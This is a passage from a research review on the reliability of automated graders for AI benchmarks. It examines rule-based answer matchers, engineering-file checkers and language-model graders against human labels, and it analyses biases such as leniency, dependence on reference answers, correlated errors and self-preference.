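A model grader can read the question, but its prompt may contain an equally crude tolerance. The prompt for science problems in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) has the grader accept a number that matches the reference when rounded to one decimal place, with 6.69 and 6.7 as an example. Taken literally, this means the grader would also accept 0 when the reference is 0.04. A tester could check how a grader applies such a rule by giving it pairs of numbers just inside and just outside the tolerance.

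### How far the audit's figures can be trusted

Xin may not have given Math-Verify its inputs in the documented form. According to a 2025 copy of Hugging Face's README, LaTeX must be between delimiters such as dollar signs, and the parser extracts nothing from a bare formula. Xin's printed examples are bare formulas, and Xin doesn't describe how the code wrapped them. The code probably added delimiters at some point, because the LaTeX configuration accepted most variants. If it added them after the edit, the trailing period ended up inside the formula. In an ordinary sentence, the period comes after the closing delimiter, so extraction should leave it out. The whitespace and punctuation result could therefore be partly an artefact of how the delimiters were added.

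The two configurations also differ from those Hugging Face recommends for model output. Xin calls LaTeX extraction alone the library's default, but according to the README, the default looks for both LaTeX and plain expressions. Xin tested version 0.9.0, which may differ from the version the README describes. The audit has no figure for the combined setting.

Developers use Hugging Face's library in different ways. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment*, part of a reinforcement learning library, puts the reference in a box and searches the model's response for both kinds of expression. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier* has an option to wrap both answers in LaTeX before comparing them. However, an evaluator in the OpenCompass evaluation toolkit extracts LaTeX from both the response and the reference, so Xin's LaTeX-only setting resembles one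 in use.

The audit also does not measure how often models write such variants. Xin acknowledges that the variants are not equally common in real outputs and does not estimate the effect on benchmark scores. Xin still calls the results a lower bound on the rejection rate for real outputs, citing a figure of 38% that Cai and colleagues had taken from earlier work. This does not follow, because half of the test consists of whitespace and punctuation edits, and it could just as well overstate that rate.

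Dropping the synthetic answers changes the order of the matchers, although Xin reports that it does not. The cascade then comes first with 88.3%, just ahead of the string normalizer with 87.8%, and the spread narrows from 41 points to 31.

The audit is a preprint, and its only author, Xin, wrote the edits, decided what was in scope and interpreted the results. Xin publishes the scope decisions so that others can contest them. Until someone repeats the audit with documented inputs, the percentages are best treated as provisional. The tolerance error follows from the formula, so it doesn't depend on any of this.

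### Checks on engineering files

The same approach works for tasks with many right answers, although the test cases take more effort to build. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,301 tasks in which AI agents use engineering software to produce files such as 3D models and circuit designs. Experts write the acceptance criteria for each task, and an AI system turns them into a program that reopens the submitted files and checks properties such as dimensions and connections. Any design that meets the criteria should pass, whether or not it resembles the reference solution.

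Gao and colleagues validated these programs by requiring that reference solutions and valid alternatives pass and that defective submissions fail. The task authors assigned the expected verdicts before running each program, and a second annotator reviewed those verdicts without relying on the program's output.

| Submissions | Number | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions, sampled at random | 96 | 96 | 0 |
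| Valid alternatives made with other simulation software | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Valid alternative designs | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Empty submissions | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Reports of results without the required files | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The perfect score on reference solutions is weak evidence, because all 96 passed "after review and repair" and Gao and colleagues do not report how many failed at first. The alternatives are more informative, since a program that only compared files with the reference would have rejected them, but they cover only a few kinds of task.

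The defective submissions were easy to reject because they were empty or lacked required files. By the 3/n rule, 42 rejections out of 42 would limit the false acceptance rate to about 7%, but only for submissions of that kind. Complete designs with a small fault are harder to judge. In one failed run, an agent submitted a camera mount with 3.70 mm³ of leftover material in a hole where the task allowed 0.1 mm³, and the program detected it. A systematic test could take reference solutions and leave 0.2 mm³ of material in the hole, or move the hole slightly beyond its tolerance. The right verdict would still be certain because the criterion sets the limit.

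*EngiWorld* also describes a case similar to Xin's missing verdicts. In another run, the agent delivered all 18 required files but used the wrong name for a column in one of them, so the program could not read the diameter of a hole. It stopped before checking the rest of the geometry and failed the submission. The task had specified the column name, so the rejection was justified, but it does not show whether the design was sound.

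### The same tests for model graders

Few published studies seem to test model graders on answer equivalence in this way. Liu and colleagues had a language model write up to three equivalent forms of each reference answer, but used these forms to train their grader, not to test it.

The closest test uses worked solutions instead of final answers. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, generated linear equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 and solved each by the usual route or by an unusual one, such as first doubling both sides. A third of the solutions were valid at every step, a third contained an error that led to a wrong answer, and a third contained an invalid step but still ended with the right answer. A program using exact arithmetic determined the right verdict for every step. Three open-weight models judged 1,080 solutions that took the usual route and 1,080 that took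 an unusual one.

All three graders rejected few valid solutions that took the usual route but most of those that took an unusual one. The false rejection rate rose from 1.7% to 75.6% for GPT-OSS 20B, from 6.1% to 83.9% for Qwen3-14B and from 7.8% to 85.3% for Phi-4-Reasoning. The table shows the share of unusual solutions that two of the models judged correctly, before and after training on examples whose explanations a stronger model had refined. The figures for flawed solutions are averages across the two kinds of flaw.

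| Grader | Valid solutions | Flawed solutions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 24% | 72% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, trained | 95% | 68% | 81% |
| Qwen3-14B | 16% | 71% | 44% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 86% | 20% | 53% |

Before training, neither model did better than chance on the unusual solutions. A test needs both kinds of edit, as the last row shows. Qwen3-14B appears to improve enormously if only valid solutions are counted, but after training it accepts nearly every solution, including invalid ones.

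Mazdarani and Toxtli also asked the models whether the final answer satisfied the equation, regardless of the steps. An unusual route to the answer should not affect this verdict. But when flawed solutions with a right final answer took an unusual route, the share of correct verdicts fell from 97% to 68% for GPT-OSS 20B and from 99% to 57% for Phi-4-Reasoning.

These graders were small models working on one narrow kind of problem, so stronger graders may do much better. Mazdarani and Toxtli also counted malformed responses as errors, so some apparent false rejections may be cases where the grader gave no verdict.

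Tests with edits written by a language model cover more subjects, but the right verdict is less certain. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini rewrite responses so that the verdict should flip or stay the same, then used a second model and human reviewers to check the rewrites. The reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 agent transcripts in one set. The tasks concerned safety, misuse and essay scoring, not whether answers were correct. Three benchmarks included layout changes, such as blank lines and extra spaces, and on two of them the graders had their lowest average scores on those changes. That resembles Xin's whitespace result, but each test had only ten responses, so a single changed verdict moves a score by ten points.

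In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) measured how often such edits are usable. They had a model devise tests for graders of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. A panel of three GPT-5.2 runs then judged whether each test suited the grader, whether the text contained the intended change and whether the expected effect on the score applied. The panel found that 57% of the candidate cases met all three conditions, compared with 61% for the harness by Dev and colleagues under the same procedure. The most common fault in the new tests was that the text did not contain the intended change. No human checked the panel's verdicts, so its error rate is unknown.

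Even so, the tests left after this filter were informative about how well graders judge faithfulness, meaning whether a summary sticks to its source. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 graders by how many of these tests each passed and compared that ranking with one based on human labels. The rank correlation was 0.85 for their tests and 0.10 for those from the older harness.

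## Comparisons of model graders with human verdicts

Constructed tests cover only the mistakes their designers thought of. To find out how a grader handles real responses, researchers ask people to judge a sample and count how often the grader's verdicts match theirs. The result depends heavily on the sample. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator at least 98% of the time on short factual answers. On responses chosen because other graders had disagreed about them, GPT-4.1 agreed with human annotators about 80% of the time and rejected four in ten correct answers.

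### Responses that divide graders

The second sample is VerifierBench, which Liu and colleagues built in 2025 to test their CompassVerifier models. They collected 1,325,293 responses from 53 models to questions from existing benchmarks, then removed the easy cases in stages.

1. Three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 judged every response, joined by Math-Verify on three sets of mathematics problems. If all the verdicts agreed, the response was dropped.
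2. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, judged the remaining responses under several prompts, reasoning step by step. Responses that got the same verdict every time went into a pool of training data.
3. Human annotators labelled about 5,000 of the responses that were still in dispute. Liu and colleagues then thinned out similar wrong answers to balance the set, which left 2,817 responses.

The annotators had marked 1,092 of these correct, 1,526 incorrect and 199 invalid. Filtering kept only about one in 470 of the collected responses, so error rates on VerifierBench are far higher than they would be on ordinary responses. But the set is too lenient in one respect, because the first stage removed every response on which the graders agreed, including any they had all misjudged.

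Liu and colleagues report accuracy and F1 for four subject areas, which is enough to work out both error rates. If a grader makes E errors and accepts R right answers, then F1 = 2R / (2R + E), and so

R = F1 × E / (2 − 2 × F1).

In science, for example, GPT-4.1 was 88.4% accurate on 379 responses, so it made 44 errors. Its F1 of 0.75 implies that it accepted 66 correct answers. Across all four areas, it made about 575 errors. It accepted about 651 of the 1,092 correct answers and rejected the other 441. The remaining errors, roughly 134, were false acceptances among the 1,725 incorrect or invalid responses.

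The table applies this calculation to nine graders. J is again one minus the sum of the two error rates. The last column shows the share of responses each grader accepted, which an evaluator would report as the score. The true share of right answers is 39%.

| Grader | False rejection | False acceptance | J | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 33% | 0.09 | 37% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20% | 50% | 0.30 | 62% |
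| GPT-4o | 51% | 9% | 0.40 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32% | 16% | 0.52 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 8% | 0.52 | 28% |
| Tencent's 7B verifier | 39% | 11% | 0.49 | 30% |
| xVerify-8B | 38% | 10% | 0.51 | 30% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 13% | 13% | 0.73 | 42% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 10% | 10% | 0.80 | 41% |

Repeating the calculation with the results that Liu and colleagues give for each answer type changes these error rates by less than two points.

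The same responses would score 24% if graded by GPT-4o and 62% if graded by Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen2.5-7B gives the score closest to the true one, although it barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, because the right answers it rejects and the wrong answers it accepts happen to cancel out. Matching a known score therefore doesn't show that a grader can judge individual answers correctly.

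The graders also err in different directions. Liu and colleagues found that most of the disputed responses were wrong, and suggested that model graders may therefore tend to accept wrong answers. That fits Qwen3-30B-A3B, which accepts half of the wrong answers. The two OpenAI models instead reject right answers about five times as often as they accept wrong ones. The disputed responses were selected using Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, so a wrong one shows only that at least one of those graders accepted it.

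Formulas account for many of the false rejections. Of the 343 responses with a formula as the answer, CompassVerifier-32B correctly accepted about 86, GPT-4.1 accepted 16, and GPT-4o accepted 7. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were 69% and 67% accurate on formulas, about what a program would get by rejecting all of them. Multiple-choice answers were much easier to judge, and GPT-4.1 judged 89% of them correctly.

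All the general models had to give their verdicts without reasoning first. This severely restricts them when they must recognize that two long expressions are equal, and they might do considerably better if allowed to reason. The test does show how they perform when an evaluator asks for a single letter to save money.

### What training a verifier adds

The last four graders in the table are smaller models trained only for grading. xVerify was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, and Tencent's verifier and the CompassVerifier models are versions of Qwen2.5. Training raised average accuracy over the four areas from 57.9% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B to 87.5% for CompassVerifier-7B.

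Most of that gain came from training on labelled examples, which alone brought the accuracy to 84.0%. Adding only equivalent versions of reference formulas raised it to 86.7%, adding only examples modelled on known grader mistakes raised it to 86.4%, and adding both gave the final 87.5%.

CompassVerifier has an advantage on this benchmark because its training examples reflect the same grading conventions as the test labels. Some of these conventions are debatable. Under the annotators' rules, a multiple-choice response is wrong if it names the right option but follows it with unrelated text from another option. A number given to more decimal places than the reference is also wrong if it rounds to a different value. A grader that had not seen these rules could understand the answer and still disagree with the label. Liu and colleagues left out numerical questions where the acceptable margin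 was unclear, which removed one common source of such disagreements.

The results above count invalid responses as incorrect by convention, but Liu and colleagues also asked graders to identify them separately. GPT-4.1's average accuracy then fell from 81.1% to 74.4%, while CompassVerifier-32B's fell only from 90.8% to 89.4%. General models often failed to detect responses that broke off or kept repeating themselves. The distinction may not matter for a benchmark score, since both labels score zero, but a developer needs it to tell whether a model lacks knowledge or ran out of space.

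Liu and colleagues also tested their CompassVerifier models on the hard part of VerifyBench, a human-labelled benchmark by Yan and colleagues. (Li and colleagues published a different benchmark under the same name, so two "VerifyBench" scores may not be comparable.) CompassVerifier kept its lead on these labels, which Liu and colleagues had not written. Its 32B model reached 89.7% accuracy and an F1 of 81.1% with the prompt written for CompassVerifier. DeepSeek-V3 reached 81.8% and 62.2% with the same prompt, and xVerify-8B reached 83.2% and 70.7% with its own.

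These accuracies overstate how well the graders judge, because most answers in the hard part are wrong. The published figures don't include the exact share of right answers, but it must be between 22% and about 32%. The right answers that CompassVerifier-7B accepted make up 22% of the set, and the error counts of the other graders give the maximum. A grader that rejected every answer would therefore be at least 68% accurate, which is better than Qwen2.5-7B's 65.4%. The same limits imply that DeepSeek-V3 rejected between 33% and 54% of the right answers, even though its accuracy was above 80%.

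Liu and colleagues then replaced their prompt with VerifyBench's. Qwen2.5-72B lost about 15 points of accuracy on the same responses and labels, while DeepSeek-V3 and CompassVerifier-32B each lost three. xVerify and Tencent's verifier could not follow the new instructions. A measured error rate therefore applies only to the model and prompt that were tested together, and an evaluator who changes the prompt has to validate the model again.

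### Short factual answers

Model graders can agree with humans much more often when answers are short and the reference is enough to decide whether they are correct. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well language models' uncertainty can be measured, used GPT-5 as its grader. To check GPT-5's grades, one human annotator labelled 50 outputs per model for each of three types of question, following the same guidelines.

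Questions of the first type had a single right answer, and GPT-5's verdicts matched the annotator's on 98.0% of the outputs. Questions of the second type asked for any one item from a list, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, and the verdicts matched on 99.3%. The grader had the reference answer for both types. It was prompted to accept aliases, such as Robert Zimmerman for Bob Dylan, and, for questions with a single right answer, to reject responses that offered several candidates.

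The 99.3% figure fits one disagreement in 150 outputs, and 98.0% would then be three. These are too few to estimate the rate of false acceptances or false rejections closely. GPT-5 marked about 23% of the single-answer responses in the whole data set wrong, which would be about 35 in 150. If all three disagreements were false acceptances, the false acceptance rate would be around 9%, and if all three were false rejections, about 3% of right answers would have been rejected.

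Agreement was 100% on the third type, ambiguous questions with a key detail missing. The grader only had to decide whether the model had asked for clarification or answered. Three of the five models never asked in 539 attempts, and the one that asked most often did so in 3.5% of them. A random sample of 50 outputs per model would contain only about two requests for clarification in total, so a program that always returned "answered" would agree with the annotator about 99% of the time.

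The results for the first two types are still good evidence that a strong grader makes few mistakes on one-line factual answers. They don't transfer to formulas or long explanations, where the grader has to decide what counts as the same answer.

### Answers about fire-safety law

Legal questions are harder to grade because a good answer can be more or less complete. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, collected 876 questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, along with the official replies. Using each question and its official reply, GPT-4o graded several models' answers as 1 if they were factually correct and comprehensive enough, or 0 if not.

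To validate the grader, two of the researchers independently rated answers written by GPT-4o. They had access to the official reply and the relevant legal texts. Their agreement with each other was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. The table compares the grader's verdicts with the human verdicts, as percentages of all the answers.

| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
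| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grader agreed with the human verdict in 88.3% of cases. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers, or 15.0% of the 72.0% that were correct. It wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers, or 3.2% of the 28.0% that were incorrect. The kappa between grader and humans works out at 0.74, so the grader agreed with the researchers noticeably less than they agreed with each other.

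Nearly all the grader's errors were failing answers that the humans passed, so they lowered the score. The grader passed 62.1% of the answers, ten percentage points fewer than the humans did. When GPT-4o was given the relevant laws, its published score was 59.0%. The correction formula raises this to about 68% if the same error rates apply.

Chae and colleagues examined the disagreements and found that condition doubtful. The grader tended to reject answers that gave more specific detail than a brief official reply. A model that habitually adds detail would therefore have more correct answers rejected than a terse one, and the grader could rank the two in the wrong order. The grader also rejected some accurate answers that it judged not specific enough, and it wrongly accepted some generic answers that left out a necessary name, such as the ministry responsible.

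These cases are difficult to diagnose because the grading prompt combines accuracy and completeness in a single digit. Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) separate two judgements of this kind in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*. One language model rewrites a mathematics problem, another tries to solve it, and a third checks whether the problem still has the same meaning and whether the solver's answer matches the reference. The checker returns one of four letters, one for each combination. If people label both points separately, they can see whether the checker misread the problem or the answer. Agreement on the letter alone would not show which judgement was wrong, and it would be lower than agreement on either point if the mistakes fell on different items. Two judgements that were each right 95% of the time would then give the right letter only 90% of the time.

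### Scores on a rubric

At the research organization RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared the rubric scores of model graders with those of human experts on four kinds of material:

- 235 argumentative essays by school pupils, scored from 1 to 6 by two or three experts each
- 48 answers to specialized biology questions, all written by the small model Mistral-7B and scored by three biologists with doctorates
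- 596 responses to harmful requests, each judged by three people, whose verdicts add up to a score from 0 to 3
- 70 records of AI agents attempting to order DNA sequences through a supplier's software, each scored from 0 to 6 by one of three biologists

The researchers tested five general models, including GPT-4.1, with different kinds of prompt. The simplest prompt contained the experts' rubric and asked for a score. Another used a version of the rubric that a language model had rewritten to be clearer and more detailed. A third came from DSPy, a program that searches for the wording with the smallest error on a set of practice examples. Language models wrote and scored these examples. The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from the expert score, as a percentage of the scale.

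| Material | Original rubric | Rewritten rubric | DSPy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 13.4% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| Biology answers | 12.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% |
| Harmful requests | 9.8% | 43.6% | 46.9% |
| DNA orders | 3.8% | 13.3% | 18.8% |

An error of 13.4% is roughly two-thirds of a point on the essays' six-point scale. The more elaborate prompts rarely helped and sometimes made the grading much worse. Dev and colleagues suspect that DSPy fitted the prompt's wording too closely to the artificial examples. On the DNA orders, four of the five models had exactly the same error, 18.8%, with the DSPy prompt. Most likely, they gave nearly every record the same score. If so, a grader could get an error of 18.8% without using the records' contents at all.

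Splitting the rubric into separate yes-or-no questions helped some weaker models grade the biology answers more accurately. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error, for example, fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. GPT-4.1's error rose from 12.0% to 14.4%, a difference small enough to be chance.

The average distance between a grader's scores and the experts' doesn't show whether the grader tends to score too high or too low. A grader that scores half the essays one point too high and half one point too low has the same average distance as one that scores every essay one point too high, but only the first gets the average score right. The average signed difference from the experts' scores distinguishes the two. If the score decides whether an answer passes, one also needs to know how often the grader passes answers the experts would fail and how often it fails answers they would pass.

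Dev and colleagues also compared the grader with non-experts. Three administrative assistants each scored 47 essays after a training module, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology scored all 48 biology answers. On the essays, the administrative assistants' average error was about 16%, and GPT-4.1's was three points lower, a difference unlikely to be chance. On the biology answers, the research assistants' error was 18.7%, and GPT-4.1's was 5.3 points lower in a simple comparison. After the researchers adjusted for differences between individual graders, that gap shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

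With three people per task, one unusually good or careless grader can decide the result, and Dev and colleagues describe this part as a small pilot. The cost difference is easier to establish. They estimate that GPT-4.1 was more than a thousand times cheaper than the assistants and more than 400 times cheaper than people hired at crowdsourcing rates. The comparison supports using a model in place of untrained graders for similar material, but it doesn't show that a model can replace the experts, whose scores were treated as correct.

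### Errors in the human labels

All these error rates are measured against human verdicts, so a few human mistakes can distort them badly. Suppose a perfect grader judges 1,000 answers, 900 right and 100 wrong, and the annotators mislabel 2% of each kind. They mark 18 right answers as wrong and 2 wrong answers as right. The grader accepts 18 of the 116 answers labelled wrong, so its false acceptance rate appears to be 16% when it is really zero. If half the answers were right and half wrong, the same rate of mislabelling would produce an apparent false acceptance rate of only 2%.

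The fire-safety study has this problem to some degree. A kappa of 0.88 means that the two researchers disagreed on about 5% of the answers, while the grader's false acceptances were only 0.9%. All of those false acceptances could therefore be right answers that the researchers marked wrong. The true rate could also be higher than 3.2%, because a wrong answer that both the grader and the researchers accepted would count as a correct acceptance.

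If annotators re-examine only the cases where the grader disagreed with them, every correction improves the grader's figures, and the mistakes they share with it stay hidden. They can avoid this by also re-examining a random sample of the agreements. In the RAND study, only one expert scored each DNA order record, so there is no way to tell how much of the 3.8% error is the grader's and how much is the expert's.

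A grader's agreement with human labels also depends on which models wrote the answers. VerifierBench consists of responses from models such as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, and the biology answers all came from Mistral-7B. Newer models may give longer answers or make subtler mistakes, and the fire-safety grader wrongly rejected answers just because they included extra detail. Improvements in the grader may offset these changes, but an old validation cannot show whether they have.

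## Experiments on systematic biases of model graders

Comparing a grader's verdicts with human labels shows how often it errs on a set of answers, but not why. To find the causes, researchers change one part of the set-up, such as the reference answer, the model that wrote the response or the number of graders, and keep the rest fixed. The biases they find are more harmful than random mistakes of the same frequency, because a larger benchmark does not average them out.

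### Accepting too much

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, studied a task on which most graders accept nearly everything. They gave 14 language models 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and asked each model to fix the programs and write comments explaining the mistakes. All 14 models then judged every model's comments as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled 5,973 comments from six of the models and found 453 (7.6%) invalid, because they were incorrect or referred to code that was not in the student's program.

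Most of the graders accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. A grader with exactly those rates would raise the average score only slightly, passing 94.4% of the comments when 92.4% are valid. But its Youden's index (J) is only 0.21, so it would shrink the gap between the best of the six models (95.4% valid comments) and the worst (86.5%) from 8.9 points to 1.9.

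The prompt may have contributed to the leniency by attributing the comments to a teaching assistant and including a worked example of a valid comment.

A majority vote of the 14 graders did not help, since it caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a *minority veto*, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 graders call it invalid. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and kept 95.5% of the valid ones. With the veto, the largest error in any of the six models' scores was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 with the majority vote.

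The veto is also less affected by missing verdicts. In 9.7% of cases, a grader gave no usable verdict because its output did not follow the required format. The majority rule needed eight votes for "valid", so a missing verdict counted against the comment, and the rule's largest error was 14.8 points before the researchers repaired the data. The veto counts only explicit rejections, and the repair changed its results little.

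Based on its rates on the labelled comments, however, the veto rejects about 250 valid comments and 140 invalid ones, so nearly two-thirds of what it rejects is valid. It also misses the other 313 invalid comments. The method requires 14 graders for each comment, and human labels to choose the threshold. Jain and colleagues chose a threshold of four because it worked best on their labelled comments, so it may do worse elsewhere.

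Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. The 14 graders unanimously recognized only about 58% of the valid comments, so letting any single grader veto a comment could reject up to 42% of the valid ones. It would still miss the 26% or 29% of invalid comments (the paper gives both figures) that no grader caught.

The second remedy in *Beyond Consensus* corrects the score without changing the individual verdicts. It fits the relation between a pass rate and a grader's two error rates to all 196 combinations of grader and graded model, using human labels for some of the models to anchor the error rates. With labels for five models, the error in the sixth model's score averaged 1.2 points. With no labels, the error was 15.8 points. Labelling took about 200 hours for five models. The method also assumes that a grader has the same error rates for every model it judges, which often isn't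 true.

### What a correct or incorrect reference does

The graders of student comments had no expert reference to compare with. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering et al., 2025) tested how much a reference helps, and whether a grader needs one for questions it can answer itself. Six models each answered 200 questions, 160 about business and finance and 40 about mathematics and reasoning. Three annotators, who were finance professionals for the finance questions, marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

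Five of the models then graded the remaining responses. Each model reasoned before giving a verdict, and its grade was the majority verdict of five runs. The table shows the graders' agreement with the annotators (Cohen's kappa), split by whether the grader had answered the question correctly itself.

| Grader | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered correctly, expert reference | Answered incorrectly, no reference | Answered incorrectly, own answer as reference | Answered incorrectly, expert reference |
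|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

On questions that a grader could not answer itself, its unaided verdicts were little better than chance. An expert reference raised agreement for every grader, both on questions it could answer and on those it could not, and the gain was by far the largest on those it could not. Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong responses, which probably differs between these two groups of questions. Comparing kappa between the groups is therefore less reliable than comparing it across the three reference conditions, in which each grader judged the same responses.

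Krumdick and colleagues also tested faulty references, using the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. People edited the expert references to reach a wrong answer while keeping their style. The graders did worse with these edited references than with none. Averaged over the five graders, kappa was 0.69 with the expert reference, 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the edited one.

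When the reference was wrong, the graders rejected many right responses and accepted few wrong ones, as expected, since a right response contradicts a wrong reference. Sometimes a grader detected the error and did not follow the reference. This helps when the answer key contains mistakes, but it violates prompts that tell the grader to always trust the reference, as the one in *CompassVerifier* does.

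A model can write the reference answers if people check them. GPT-4o's own answers, once people had confirmed they were correct, gave a kappa of 0.61. Building a key this way takes less work than writing one by hand, but the checking is necessary because 15 of the 40 GPT-4 references that came with the mathematics and reasoning questions had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

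Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, varied which model wrote the response. They had 15 models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, then had the same models grade the solutions without a reference answer. To compare the solving models fairly, they measured error detection only on problems where every model had produced at least one wrong solution.

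In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly every grader rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions when a stronger model had written them, and this held in all three subjects. Graders accepted a high share of correct solutions even from weaker models, and only a slightly higher share from stronger ones. The mathematics result also appears in the section on imperfect graders, as a reason not to reuse old error rates.

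Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the kind of mistakes that strong models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, make arithmetic errors or never state a final answer. A strong model might overlook a case early on and reason consistently from there, so its solution has no obvious error for a grader to find. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to classify 98,782 wrong solutions and found fewer surface errors in those written by more capable models.

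Some of the drop may come from faulty labels. Every model "fails" a problem whose answer key is wrong, so the selection favours such problems. Strong models are the most likely to solve them correctly, and a grader that accepts those solutions is wrongly counted as making an error. Faulty labels can't explain most of the drop, though. If the grader really caught 68% of Qwen3-32B's mistakes, about three-quarters of the solutions labelled wrong would have to be right for the measured rate to fall to 17%.

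Problem difficulty mainly affected the grading of correct solutions. According to Gupta and Joshi, the false rejection rate in Zhou and colleagues' experiment was 49.0% on the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% on the easiest. A grader without a reference tends to solve the problem itself and compare the results, so it may reject a correct solution to a hard problem because its own is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o had made a mistake solving the problem in 39.1% of the false rejections they examined on hard problems.

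A grader that solves the question itself and compares answers can do worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options, and the grader always picks a wrong one and accepts only solutions that match it. It rejects every right solution. Wrong solutions name one of the two wrong options, so it rejects only about half of them. Its balanced accuracy is about 25%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Zhou and colleagues give this as the reason graders scored below 50% on the hardest logic questions.

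They tried one prompt that told the grader to solve the problem first and another that told it to check each step. They also tested a much larger grader, with 235 billion parameters, and two models that reason at length before giving a verdict. Mistakes by stronger authors remained harder to detect in every case, although the two reasoning models caught more mistakes as the problems got easier.

This limits how much a grader can help as a filter. On fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering solutions with GPT-4o cut the gap between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B from 10.3 points to 2.5, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's mistakes. Filtering helped the strongest models much less. The same difficulty arises when a weaker model checks a stronger model's translations into Lean, which a later section discusses.

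### Nine graders, about two votes

Adding graders works well only if they make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model had to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct verdict was the majority view of 100 human annotators. This task differs from grading answers, but it has a fixed set of verdicts and an unusually well-measured standard of correctness.

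Kohli recorded which pairs each grader got wrong and computed the correlation between the errors of every two graders. The correlation is 1 if both err on exactly the same pairs and 0 if their errors are unrelated. With k graders and an average correlation φ, the number of effective votes is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

The average correlation between the graders' errors was 0.391, so the nine graders were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more similar graders can't raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. For example, two graders that are each wrong on 30% of the items would both be wrong on about 17% of them at this correlation, compared with 9% if their errors were unrelated.

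The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single grader on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent graders with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine graders agreed, which happened on 319 pairs, they were wrong on 29 (9.1%).

Ambiguous sentences explain only part of this. The graders had 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, slightly more than on the full set. Human annotators make correlated errors too. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten would have 5.8 effective votes on the same material, though the comparison favors people because the majority verdict of the human annotators is treated as correct.

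The panel had 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes on two other sets of language questions, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where graders choose the better of two responses. The best single grader beat the panel on all three. However, identifying the best grader requires labelled examples, so a panel can still protect against picking a bad one.

Choosing graders from different companies did not make their votes independent. The three most strongly correlated pairs came from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.603). More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, except for one unstable method that helped on one set and hurt on another. Asking the graders to reason before answering lowered the number of effective votes to 1.94.

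The comments on student programs show a similar pattern on a task closer to answer grading. If 14 independent graders each caught 20% of the invalid comments, together they would miss about 4%. The 14 graders in Jain and colleagues' data together missed more than a quarter.

### Preferring their own answers

A model that ranks its own answers above other models' answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model far better than its rival could correctly prefer its own answer every time, and that early measures of self-preference would have counted this as bias.

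Researchers can separate the two by using questions with checkable answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Each grader saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if it chose a different answer each time. They then looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

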